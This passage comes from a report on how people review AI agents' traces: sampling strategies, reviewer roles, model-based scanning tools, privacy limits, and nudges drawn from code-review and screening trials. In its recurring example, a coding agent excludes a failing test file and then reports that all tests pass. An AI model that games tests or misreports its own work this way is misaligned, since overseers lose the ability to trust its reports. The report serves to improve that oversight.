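
"Informative" is a looser measure than "contains a serious fault", and the experts disagreed on how to apply it. One called 57 per cent of traces informative and another 74 per cent. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their signals miss traces that read smoothly but are factually wrong. The signals would probably miss the date-parser run, because the agent neither repeated itself nor annoyed anyone.

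Choosing traces by length can also mislead. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 coding traces in which the usual link between long runs and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Long runs may be attempts at hard tasks, so comparing runs of the same task would be a fairer way to look for outliers.

Disagreement between models is another possible signal of which traces to read. *EviSearch* (2026) tested it on data extracted from clinical trials, not on traces. The cells it selected for review made up 15.6 per cent of the table but contained 40 per cent of the errors. Checking them raised accuracy from 91.7 to 95.2 per cent, while checking the same number at random raised it only to 93.0. But about a third of all the errors were in cells that both models had left empty, so agreement between models is poor evidence that nothing is missing.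 People had to review 63 per cent of the table to catch those errors as well.

Any weighted sample distorts the counts, so the team has to record how likely each trace was to be picked. In a large study of agent runs, *Harness-Bench* (2026) samples 60 runs that scored below full marks and 20 that earned full marks for each configuration, and records the selection probabilities.

In an invented example, a filter picks 50 of 1,000 runs, and a reader goes through all 50 plus a random 50 of the other 950. The reader finds 20 failures among the picked runs and 2 among the random ones. The failure rate among the traces read is 22 per cent, which is far too high an estimate for all 1,000 runs. Each randomly chosen trace represents 19 runs, so the estimated total is 20 + 2 × 19 = 58 failures, or 5.8 per cent.

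Husain and Shankar recommend starting with varied or random traces, relying more on signals to choose traces as the team learns, and keeping some random traces in every batch. Traces chosen by signals reveal more problems per hour of reading, but the team needs the random ones to estimate how common each problem is.

### Who reads, and with what tools

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar would give the final say to one "benevolent dictator" who knows the subject and the users, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. They are sceptical of outsourcing the work, because outsiders lack unwritten knowledge of the product, and the people who could fix the product learn less. People new to the subject can still contribute early on. Husain says he often finds faults when working in fields he doesn't know, such as a chatbot getting confused when people send one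 thought as several short text messages.

Using a single reader keeps judgments consistent, which matters because even experts disagree. The three experts in *Signals* agreed only moderately on which traces were informative, though they agreed much more on the main problem in the 130 traces that all three found informative. A single reader also avoids arguments about borderline cases, but the team can't see how much depends on that person's taste. Having a second person independently read ten of the same traces is a quick way to check. For teams with several readers, *AI Evals* recommends labelling traces independently, then discussing the labels and writing a clearer rule.

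A review queue turns a sample of traces into a to-do list. In Langfuse, each item opens the relevant model response beside a field for a free-text note and another for a pass or fail verdict. Langfuse's example queue is named after the date and the task, but not the person who will read it. A team can assign a reader and a due date to each queue, or to each trace in it, so that it can see who has fallen behind and which traces nobody has read. Someone also needs to cover for the reader during absences so that reviews continue.

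Husain and Shankar prefer purpose-built review screens to general ones, and think a team can now make one in hours with a coding agent. The screen should display an email as an email, keep tool output folded until the reader wants it, and have keyboard shortcuts to record a verdict and open the next trace. It should also show the actual result, such as the confirmed appointment, so that a reader without technical knowledge can judge it. For a coding agent, it would also be useful to list every test that failed during the run and whether it later passed. With that list, a reader of the date-parser run would hardly need to find step six.

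Husain says that teams that build their own tools improve their products about ten times faster. He gives no measurements, and these teams were probably keener on the work to begin with.

For very long traces, the advice is to look for the earliest fault, starting with the parts the user saw. If that is still too much to read, the team can ask an expert which passages they would need to check, then build a tool that extracts those passages and links each one to its place in the trace. The expert should also test the tool, since it may leave out an important passage.

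A table of where runs fail also helps. Each row is the last stage that worked, and each column is the first stage that failed. In an example from *AI Evals*, 12 runs failed between writing a database query and executing it, and only 2 between choosing a tool and planning a calendar entry. The reader then knows which part of the next long trace to open first.

### Scans with Insights Generator and Docent

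A scan can be as simple as a search for a word or a network address. A pattern such as "the code ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing" needs a model to read the traces. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system from Scale AI that looks for such patterns across a whole collection:

1. The operator asks a question, for example why the agent fails on a certain kind of task.
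2. Several model-driven "scouts" each read a sample of traces and propose explanations that the system can test.
3. An "orchestrator" picks the most promising explanations.
4. An "investigator" takes one explanation and tests it on every trace. It has a model extract the relevant feature from each one, then compares, say, successful and failed runs.
5. The orchestrator either sends out more scouts and investigators or writes the report. Only confirmed findings go in, each with a count and the traces that support it.

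In one sample finding, the agent's code ran without errors but used the wrong mathematical model in 94 of the 112 wrong answers that involved Python. Error marks would not reveal this, and someone who had read only five traces would have to guess how common it was.

Dividing the work between scouts and investigators makes sense because a small sample is enough to suggest a common failure, and investigators can then measure its frequency by checking every trace. But scouts have the same chance of finding a rare failure as human readers who sample as many traces. If the scouts read 50 random traces between them, they have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of traces, and nobody will investigate an explanation that no scout has proposed.

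Manglik and colleagues tested the reports on professional engineers who build agents. The engineers had 90 minutes to improve an agent that edited spreadsheets and initially passed 27.0 per cent of its test tasks. Six engineers with a report from Insights Generator raised this to 57.4 per cent on average, and six with a report from Claude Code and its subagents raised it to 43.2 per cent (*p* = 0.016). In a second experiment, with long professional tasks and eight engineers per group, scores barely changed from the initial 19.4 per cent. They were 20.5 per cent with the Insights Generator report and 18.4 per cent with the Claude Code report.

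All the engineers in a group had the same report, so each experiment compares only two reports, and one that happened to be unusually good could have produced the difference. The study also had no group that read traces without a report, and no group that had neither, so it can't show what the reports added to the engineers' own efforts.

In a separate test, a coding agent tried to improve a spreadsheet agent that passed between 41 and 44 per cent of its tasks. The spreadsheet agent's pass rate rose to 78 per cent when the coding agent had no traces or report, and to 84 per cent when it had reports from Insights Generator. This suggests that most of the gain came from letting a capable model rework the software.

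Twelve experts also rated the individual findings. The two systems scored almost the same overall, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and Insights Generator scored slightly lower on correctness. The experts agreed too little with one another for the ratings to show which system's findings were better.

A report cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on two of the benchmarks. On the long professional tasks it cost about $174, or $19 with a cheaper model. Paying someone to read hundreds of traces would cost much more. However, every trace in the study fit in a model's context window, and Manglik and colleagues say that million-token traces, which METR's investigators had to deal with, remain an open problem.

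Docent, Transluce's trace viewer, leaves more of the work to people. Manglik and colleagues describe it as using language models to summarise, group and search traces for human review. The person chooses the question and reads the results. It is well suited to following up something a reader has noticed. For example, after seeing one agent exclude a failing test file, an operator could search for others that did the same.

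### Should models do all the reading?

Models can read far more traces than people can, at a lower cost and without getting bored. At least for well-defined labels, they can also be accurate. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a model labelled what an agent was doing at each turn. People then labelled a random 200 of those turns without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with it on 94 per cent. It's reasonable to ask why people should still read traces regularly.

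The better reason for people to read traces themselves is that somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. Husain and Shankar find that people work this out while reading, so a team that delegates all its reading never fully works out what it wants. In their example, users complain of "lag", which a model may file under general performance issues, so nobody learns that slow replies are a recurring problem. Models will presumably get better at such distinctions, but the team will still have to specify which ones matter to it.

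The other reason is that a scan makes mistakes, and only an independent check can show how many. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* used a model to label the turns, but a person coded why each of the 67 unsuccessful runs had failed. In *Failure as a Process*, a model drafted the labels, then two people read each trace in full and decided every label. This is thorough but takes a lot of work, and a draft can influence the people who correct it, which is why Husain and Shankar keep the first 30 traces free of suggestions.

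For a routine scan, people need to check two things.

Operators should read the traces the scan flags, or a random sample of them if there are too many. When the failure is rare, most flagged traces will be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 traces contain the failure, and the scan flags 80 per cent of bad traces and 5 per cent of good ones. It will flag about 508 traces, of which 8 contain the failure. A reader who gives up after 30 flagged traces will probably have seen none of the 8.

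They should also read a random sample of the traces the scan didn't flag. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, the filter caught 20 of an estimated 58 failures, or about a third. That estimate is rough because it is based on two failures in 50 unflagged traces. The true share caught could be anywhere from about 13 to 81 per cent, and reading more unflagged traces would narrow that range.

Random checks can't reliably measure how many very rare failures the scan misses. If someone reads 299 unflagged traces and finds nothing, the failure could still affect almost 1 per cent of the rest, or about 95 traces out of 9,500. The alternative is to run the scan on traces with known failures, including planted ones, and count how many it catches. Husain and Shankar recommend a separate model judge for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 failed examples held back for a final test. If a judge catches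 8 of 10 known failures, its true catch rate could be between 44 and 97 per cent, and if it catches 40 of 50, the range is 66 to 90 per cent. This method only tests for failures that someone has already thought of.

### A weekly time budget

Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 traces a week, mainly outliers, and at least 100 fresh ones in each larger review. The teams they know do a larger review every two to four weeks, and after a major change or incident. New products need more frequent review, while stable ones may need it only monthly. They say error analysis and evaluation together took 60 to 80 per cent of development time on their own projects.

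Two hours a week could go like this:

| Work | Traces | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random traces from the whole week | 8 | 40 |
| Outliers, such as costly runs, repeated retries and user complaints | 7 | 35 |
| Scan hits, reading the flagged passage and its surroundings | 10 | 20 |
| Updating the counts and choosing what to fix | – | 25 |

Most of the random traces will be ones that the scan passed over, so reading them is also a way to check for failures the scan missed. Eight a week make about 400 in a year, which gives a 98 per cent chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 per cent of traces all year, and a 33 per cent chance for one that affects 0.1 per cent. After four weeks, the chance for the 1 per cent failure is only 28 per cent, so a team that has just changed its agent shouldn't rely on the weekly routine alone. It could read 100 traces straight away, which takes a little over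 eight hours at the same speed.

Five minutes per trace is realistic for a short support conversation or a small coding task, but far too little for a run of several hours. For runs that long, a team might read one or two traces a week with the help of extracts, and accept that it will learn about fewer kinds of failure.

### Privacy limits

Traces contain whatever users typed and whatever the agent opened for them, which may include medical records, private code or passwords, so the people best placed to find a fault may not be allowed to read them.

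*AI Evals* ranks several options for a team. The best is real data that the team is allowed to inspect, for example from test users or from customers who agree to share some of their traces. Customers who agree may use the product differently from those who refuse, so the failure rates in their traces may not apply to other customers.

If the developers can't see the data, the checking should be done by people who can, ideally as part of their normal work. For example, an AI research assistant for doctors could show the source of each claim, so that clinicians can correct errors as they use it. The developers can then learn from those corrections, as far as the rules on storing and sharing them allow.

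The next option is to remove or alter the sensitive details. Redaction tools miss things, so someone has to check their output. The tools can also remove the evidence of a fault. If a tool replaced every date in the date-parser's test output with "[DATE]", no reader could see that the day and month had been swapped. Substituting a different, equally ambiguous date would protect the user and keep the fault visible.

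Husain and Shankar would use invented data only as a last resort, because it can reveal some early problems but not how often they happen to real users. A model can read the traces instead, but if it runs on another company's servers, the scan sends users' data to that company. People also still need permission to read the traces the model flags.

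## Trials of reminders and other prompts to review

A team can set aside two hours a week for reading traces and still skip the reading whenever a deadline is near. A nudge is a change to the workflow, such as a reminder or a different opening page, that makes reading easier or expected without forcing anyone to read. No published trial seems to have tested whether nudges get operators to read more agent traces or find more faults in them. The available trials come from code review, medicine, X-ray screening and the use of AI advice, which all differ from trace review in important ways.

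The most closely related trial involved chatbots. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. After each reply, a second language model, by default from a different company, checked the exchange for fourteen kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and false claims to have done something. A small label below the reply showed whether the model had found any problems, and clicking on it opened an explanation with the relevant words highlighted. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily change how they behaved. A team that tries a nudge should therefore measure what people do afterwards rather than rely on their reports of greater awareness.

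### Reminders for overdue code reviews

Code review is like trace review in that someone has to read a record of another's work and can easily put it off. Two large companies have tested reminders for code review.

In *Nudge*, Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020) built a service at Microsoft that predicts how long a pull request should stay open and posts a comment when it runs over. The basic version does only this. The full version doesn't comment if anyone has worked on the pull request in the past 24 hours. It also identifies whether the author or a reviewer is causing the delay and addresses that person by name. In a trial on 147 repositories, the researchers randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests to one of the two versions or to no reminder. Developers could mark a reminder as resolved, which counted as a positive response, or as "won't fix", which counted as negative.

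| Reminder | Pull requests | Mean time open | Positive responses | Negative responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,856 | 197.2 hours | – | – |
| Basic | 4,117 | 112.6 hours | 44% | 50% |
| Full | 4,383 | 77.7 hours | 73% | 20% |

The basic version cut the time to close a pull request by 43 per cent, and the full version cut it by 61 per cent. A pull request also counts as closed if its author abandons it. Maddila and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the reviews. They assume it stayed the same but accept that a reminder could make people rush.

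The trial probably overstates the gain as well. A reminder doesn't reduce the work, so a developer who responds to it puts off something else, possibly another overdue pull request in the comparison group. Suppose a developer has two pull requests that would each stay open for 100 hours without reminders. If a reminder about one leads the developer to finish it after 80 hours and the other after 120, the trial would measure a reduction of one third, although the average is still 100 hours.

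Meta avoided much of this problem by randomising groups of engineers instead of single code changes. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) describes the experiment, which covered more than 30,000 engineers. When nobody had acted on a change for 24 hours, a bot messaged the reviewers most likely to respond. The message included some context and buttons that opened the review directly (Meta, 2022). Time in review fell by 6.8 per cent (*p* = 0.049) and the time to a reviewer's first action by 9.9 per cent (*p* = 0.010). The effect is far smaller than Microsoft's, probably partly because Meta's average includes the many reviews that were never overdue.

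Meta also worried that reminders would lead reviewers to approve changes without reading them. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* explains that the company therefore tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change. Reviewers started sooner, and their viewing time didn't differ significantly from before. This is reassuring, but it also suggests that the reminder didn't make anyone read more closely.

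A request to a whole team is easy to ignore because each member can assume that someone else will deal with it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports an experiment at Meta with 12,500 people who wrote code changes. Assigning one named reviewer instead of a team cut the time that changes spent in review by 11.6 per cent, without changing the time reviewers spent on each one.

Reminders may work less well for traces than for pull requests, because a pull request's author is waiting for the review and may complain if it is late, whereas usually nobody is waiting for a trace to be read. A review queue with due dates supplies some of that pressure, and a team can add more by holding a release until someone has read the traces.

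People also get tired of reminders, especially ones sent to the wrong person or at the wrong time. Many of the complaints about Microsoft's basic version came from authors who were waiting for a reviewer or had worked on the pull request the day before. Even the full version reminded one developer who was on holiday. Microsoft sends only one reminder per pull request. After a first trial with 15 volunteer teams, Meta grouped its messages and let developers opt out. A reminder about traces should also be sent only once, to the person whose turn it is, and only if that person hasn't already read them.

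### An extra reviewer for risky changes

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a later trial at Meta that was meant to make reviews more thorough. A model estimated how likely each code change was to cause a serious failure, and in five weeks 15,794 changes scored in the riskiest 5 per cent. Half of these went through the usual review. The other half got an additional named reviewer and a warning. If a change's author tried to merge it without resolving the warning, they saw a prompt for a reason and could continue after typing one.

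| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Long comments (at least 200 characters) | +9% |
| Versions of the code change | +4.9% |
| Changes abandoned | +13.1% |
| Changes with a final score below the risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Time reviewers spent looking | +1.0% |
| Time from publication to merging | +0.5% |

This is the best evidence here that a prompt can affect what happens in a review as well as when it happens, but it is indirect. An extra reviewer naturally adds comments, and the trial can't separate the reviewer's effect from the message's. Paraspatki and colleagues call their outcomes proxies for quality, and the trial didn't count defects that reached users.

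The risk score is a particularly doubtful outcome measure because authors can clear the warning by revising the code until the score drops. Some of these revisions will make the code safer, but others may only lower the score. A team that scores traces for risk and rewards low scores would have the same problem.

A second trial, on 5,372 changes, kept this workflow but chose the extra reviewer differently. The new method gave more weight to recent work with the author and the affected files, and less to how likely the reviewer was to respond. The chosen reviewers commented 9.9 per cent more and accepted 7.8 per cent more changes, and total viewing time rose by 10.8 per cent. The total number of comments, the number of versions and the final risk scores did not differ significantly. The trial doesn't show that reviewers who know the work find more faults, but it still makes sense to give a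 trace to someone who knows the task.

### Audit and feedback in medicine

The usual way to change professional habits in medicine is to measure people's work, compare it with a standard and tell them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviews the randomised trials of this method. The latest edition, from 2026, covers 292 studies published up to June 2020, most of them on doctors.

Among the 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement in the desired practice was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the results were at or below zero. The weighted average improvement was 6.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.1 to 8.2. If doctors followed a guideline with 60 of every 100 patients, feedback would on average raise this to about 66.

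Most of the studies were about prescribing drugs and ordering tests. They measured whether people did more of what a standard requires. That is more like reading the assigned traces than noticing what is wrong in them. Based on this evidence, telling operators how much of their assigned reading they have done might help a little.

The form of the feedback seems to matter. Cochrane found larger effects when the feedback covered one person's work instead of a team's, compared it with that of top performers, involved a respected colleague the recipient already knew, and came with a specific plan for improvement. Performance also improved more when it was poor to begin with. These findings come mostly from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect.

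Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers hadn't expected. Organisations may repeat feedback when a problem is stubborn, or recipients may stop paying attention. Either way, a weekly ranking of trace readers doesn't look promising. A colleague would probably help more by telling a reader, "You missed both runs where the agent skipped a test file, so check which tests ran after the last edit."

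### Missing what rarely appears

Someone who reads every assigned trace may still miss a serious fault because such faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts laboratory searches in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

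This applies only to rare faults in traces. Experts who read random traces for the *Signals* study found something useful to a developer in more than half of them, so ordinary problems are not rare. An attack by an agent on a real company is extremely rare, and a reader who has seen hundreds of harmless runs may have stopped expecting one. Reading a trace also takes minutes and involves judgement, while the laboratory searches take seconds, so the size of the effect may be quite different for traces.

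Most of the obvious ways to help people find rare targets in visual searches have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one improved detection. It gave people short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. Later researchers used eye tracking to show people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at, and that didn't help. A trace viewer that marks unread steps might therefore improve detection less than its designers hope.

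In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy that had worked. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the 250 real trials contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in one block, where half contained a T, or scattered among the real trials, where all contained a T. The scattered trials raised the overall share of trials with a T from 10 to 25 per cent.

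Students found more of the targets in the real trials under both arrangements (*p* < 0.001), and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. They took slightly longer to decide that a display had no target (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

Three further experiments tested why the added trials helped. When students searched for a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added trials contained it. Eye tracking showed that students' eyes went more readily to items that resembled the frequently added letter, but students didn't inspect more items. The last experiment suggested that the added trials work mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone doesn't explain the benefit.

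This suggests that planting faults in traces would help readers find similar faults but do little to help them find other kinds. For example, if a team plants only skipped tests, its readers probably won't get better at spotting leaked data.

### Planted cases in working life

During screeners' daily work, airport software plants stored images of guns, knives or bombs in the X-ray images of real bags, a method known as threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. A screener who spots a planted item learns immediately that it was not real. In the system that Becker and colleagues describe, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

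Airport practice shows that an organisation can plant cases routinely without disrupting the work. It is weaker evidence that planting cases helps screeners detect real threats, because airports have mainly used the method for training and monitoring. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that some planted images look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Screeners might learn to recognise these images as fake.

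*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each image. Test cases might still help someone who works alone, but a small team might do equally well by having a second person read some of the traces, without preparing fake ones.

Planted errors can also show how well experts check an AI system's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They also often disagreed with a wrong rating without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases when the AI was wrong and in 17 per cent when it was right. A trace reader could similarly notice something odd but leave it out of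 the notes.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. For example, people may have to give their own decision before they see the AI's.

Forcing functions reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than showing an explanation with each recommendation did. Because they improved the quality of decisions, the study is more relevant to finding faults than the trials of reminders are. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they did better with it. The forcing functions also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others, so the people on a team who most need the prompt might benefit least from it.

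The same idea could easily be applied in trace viewers by hiding the self-report, the score and any labels from a scan until the reader has entered a verdict. In the date-parser run, a reader who sees "all tests pass" first may take step six as confirmation, while one who must first write down which tests ran on the final code is more likely to notice the missing file. This adds about a minute to each trace, so it suits a small weekly sample better than a review of every run.

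### Six nudges for trace review

Practitioners' guides recommend review queues and regular readings but give no figures on whether people keep them up. The six nudges below combine that advice with what the trials suggest.

**The viewer should open on a trace instead of a chart.** Most people start with whatever page they see first, so they would start with a trace without having to decide to. The page could display one random trace from the previous day, with the dashboard one click away. An engineer investigating a sudden rise in costs needs the dashboard first and should be able to skip the trace.

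**Assigning a few traces a day to a named person** keeps people from assuming a colleague will read them, as with the named reviewers at Meta. Two or three traces before the first meeting are easier to fit in than fifteen on a Friday afternoon. The duty should rotate every week or two, partly to limit fatigue and partly because a new reader notices different things.

**Teams could require written notes on traces before a release.** This would give operators a deadline for reading traces and a consequence for not reading them. The main danger is that people in a hurry will write "looks fine" if the form accepts it. A useful note names a run and a step and describes what happened there. If the reader found nothing, the note can list what they checked. Someone other than the reader should choose the traces, so that the reader can't pick the shortest ones. As in Meta's trial, the person releasing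 the software could skip the notes by giving a reason, and the team could review the reasons later.

**Planting traces with known faults** may be enough to keep a reader expecting faults. If a reader goes through 15 traces a week and 1 per cent of runs contain a serious fault, the reader will meet about eight such runs in a year. Adding two planted traces a week raises the share of traces with a serious fault from 1 to nearly 13 per cent.

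The planted traces have to be convincing. If someone edits one result in a stored trace, the agent's later steps may no longer fit it. It is better to put the fault in the agent's working environment and record a genuine run, or to reuse old traces in which someone has already found a fault. The software should reveal that a trace was planted as soon as the reader enters a verdict, so that nobody spends time trying to fix the problem, and it should leave planted runs out of the failure counts.

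Some people will resent being tested, especially if they find out by accident. The team should tell readers in advance that it plants fake traces, and why. Medical evidence favours feedback on individual performance, but each reader can get their own results privately while the manager sees only the team's total. Using the results in pay or promotion decisions would give readers a reason to flag everything, or to warn one another about the fakes.

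Operators can read traces together once a week, since a meeting with colleagues is harder to skip than a private plan to read alone. The meeting also lets the people who build the agent hear from those who know its users, and it can end with a decision about what to fix, much like the action plans in medical feedback. One trace is enough for half an hour. Everyone should write down a verdict before the discussion starts, because otherwise the group may adopt the most senior person's opinion.

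**Teams could attach the agent's session to the code change.** Reviewers would then get the trace while they are deciding whether to accept the change, so it could affect their decision. Reviewers who are short of time won't open a link to a long trace, so the code review page could instead show the commands that ran after the last edit, each linked to its step. For the date-parser run, this list would contain the test command with its exclusion. Teams would first have to remove passwords and private data from the session, since more people can usually see a code change than a trace.

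### Better measures than traces opened

The number of traces people open is the easiest measure to collect, but it is a poor target. It rises if the viewing software shows a trace on launch, even if nobody reads it, and people can meet a manager's quota by clicking through short runs. Time on the page is harder to fake but includes time spent away from the screen.

Dissanayake and colleagues faced the same problem in designing their experiment on coding agents. A short exchange with an agent can mean that the user wasn't paying attention or had specified the task well, and a long one can consist of automatic requests for corrections. So the researchers combined the outcome of each task with records of behaviour, eye movements, physical signals and repeated questions to participants. A team at work can't track its readers' eyes, but it can combine several results that are hard to produce without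 careful reading.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, with false alarms on sound traces | Whether readers notice faults | It covers only the kinds of fault planted |
| Fixes that began with a reading | Whether reading leads to improvements | It can reward trivial fixes |
| Known faults that an earlier reader of the same trace missed | What gets past readers in real work | It covers only faults that come to light later |
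| Overlap between two independent readers | Roughly how many faults remain | Both may miss the same difficult faults |

The share of planted faults that a reader finds takes a long time to measure precisely. If a reader is given two planted traces a week and has found 12 of 20 after ten weeks, the observed rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent. Small changes from month to month are therefore very weak evidence that the reader's true rate has changed.

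A team can count the fixes that began with a trace review simply by recording the source of each fix, such as a review, a user's complaint or an alarm. It should also record how serious each problem was, since one fix that prevents data loss is worth more than ten wording changes. If three months of reading lead to no fixes, the readers may be missing faults, the agent may be very reliable, or nobody may be acting on the notes. Planted faults can help the team work out which explanation is right.

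The overlap between two readers gives an estimate without any planting. Suppose two people independently read the same 30 traces. The first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reader found half of the first reader's faults, which suggests that the second reader's 10 are about half of all the faults:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different faults, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both readers tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

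A company with many teams could use these measures to run the missing trial. It could nudge a randomly chosen half of the teams and plant the same faults in every team's traces. It would need about 97 independent readings of traces with planted faults in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 40 to 60 per cent of faults found. Ten readers in each half, each reading two of these traces a week, would produce that many in five weeks, but the company would need more because readings by the same person are not independent. The trial should also run for several months, since people may respond to a reminder in the first week and ignore it by the tenth.
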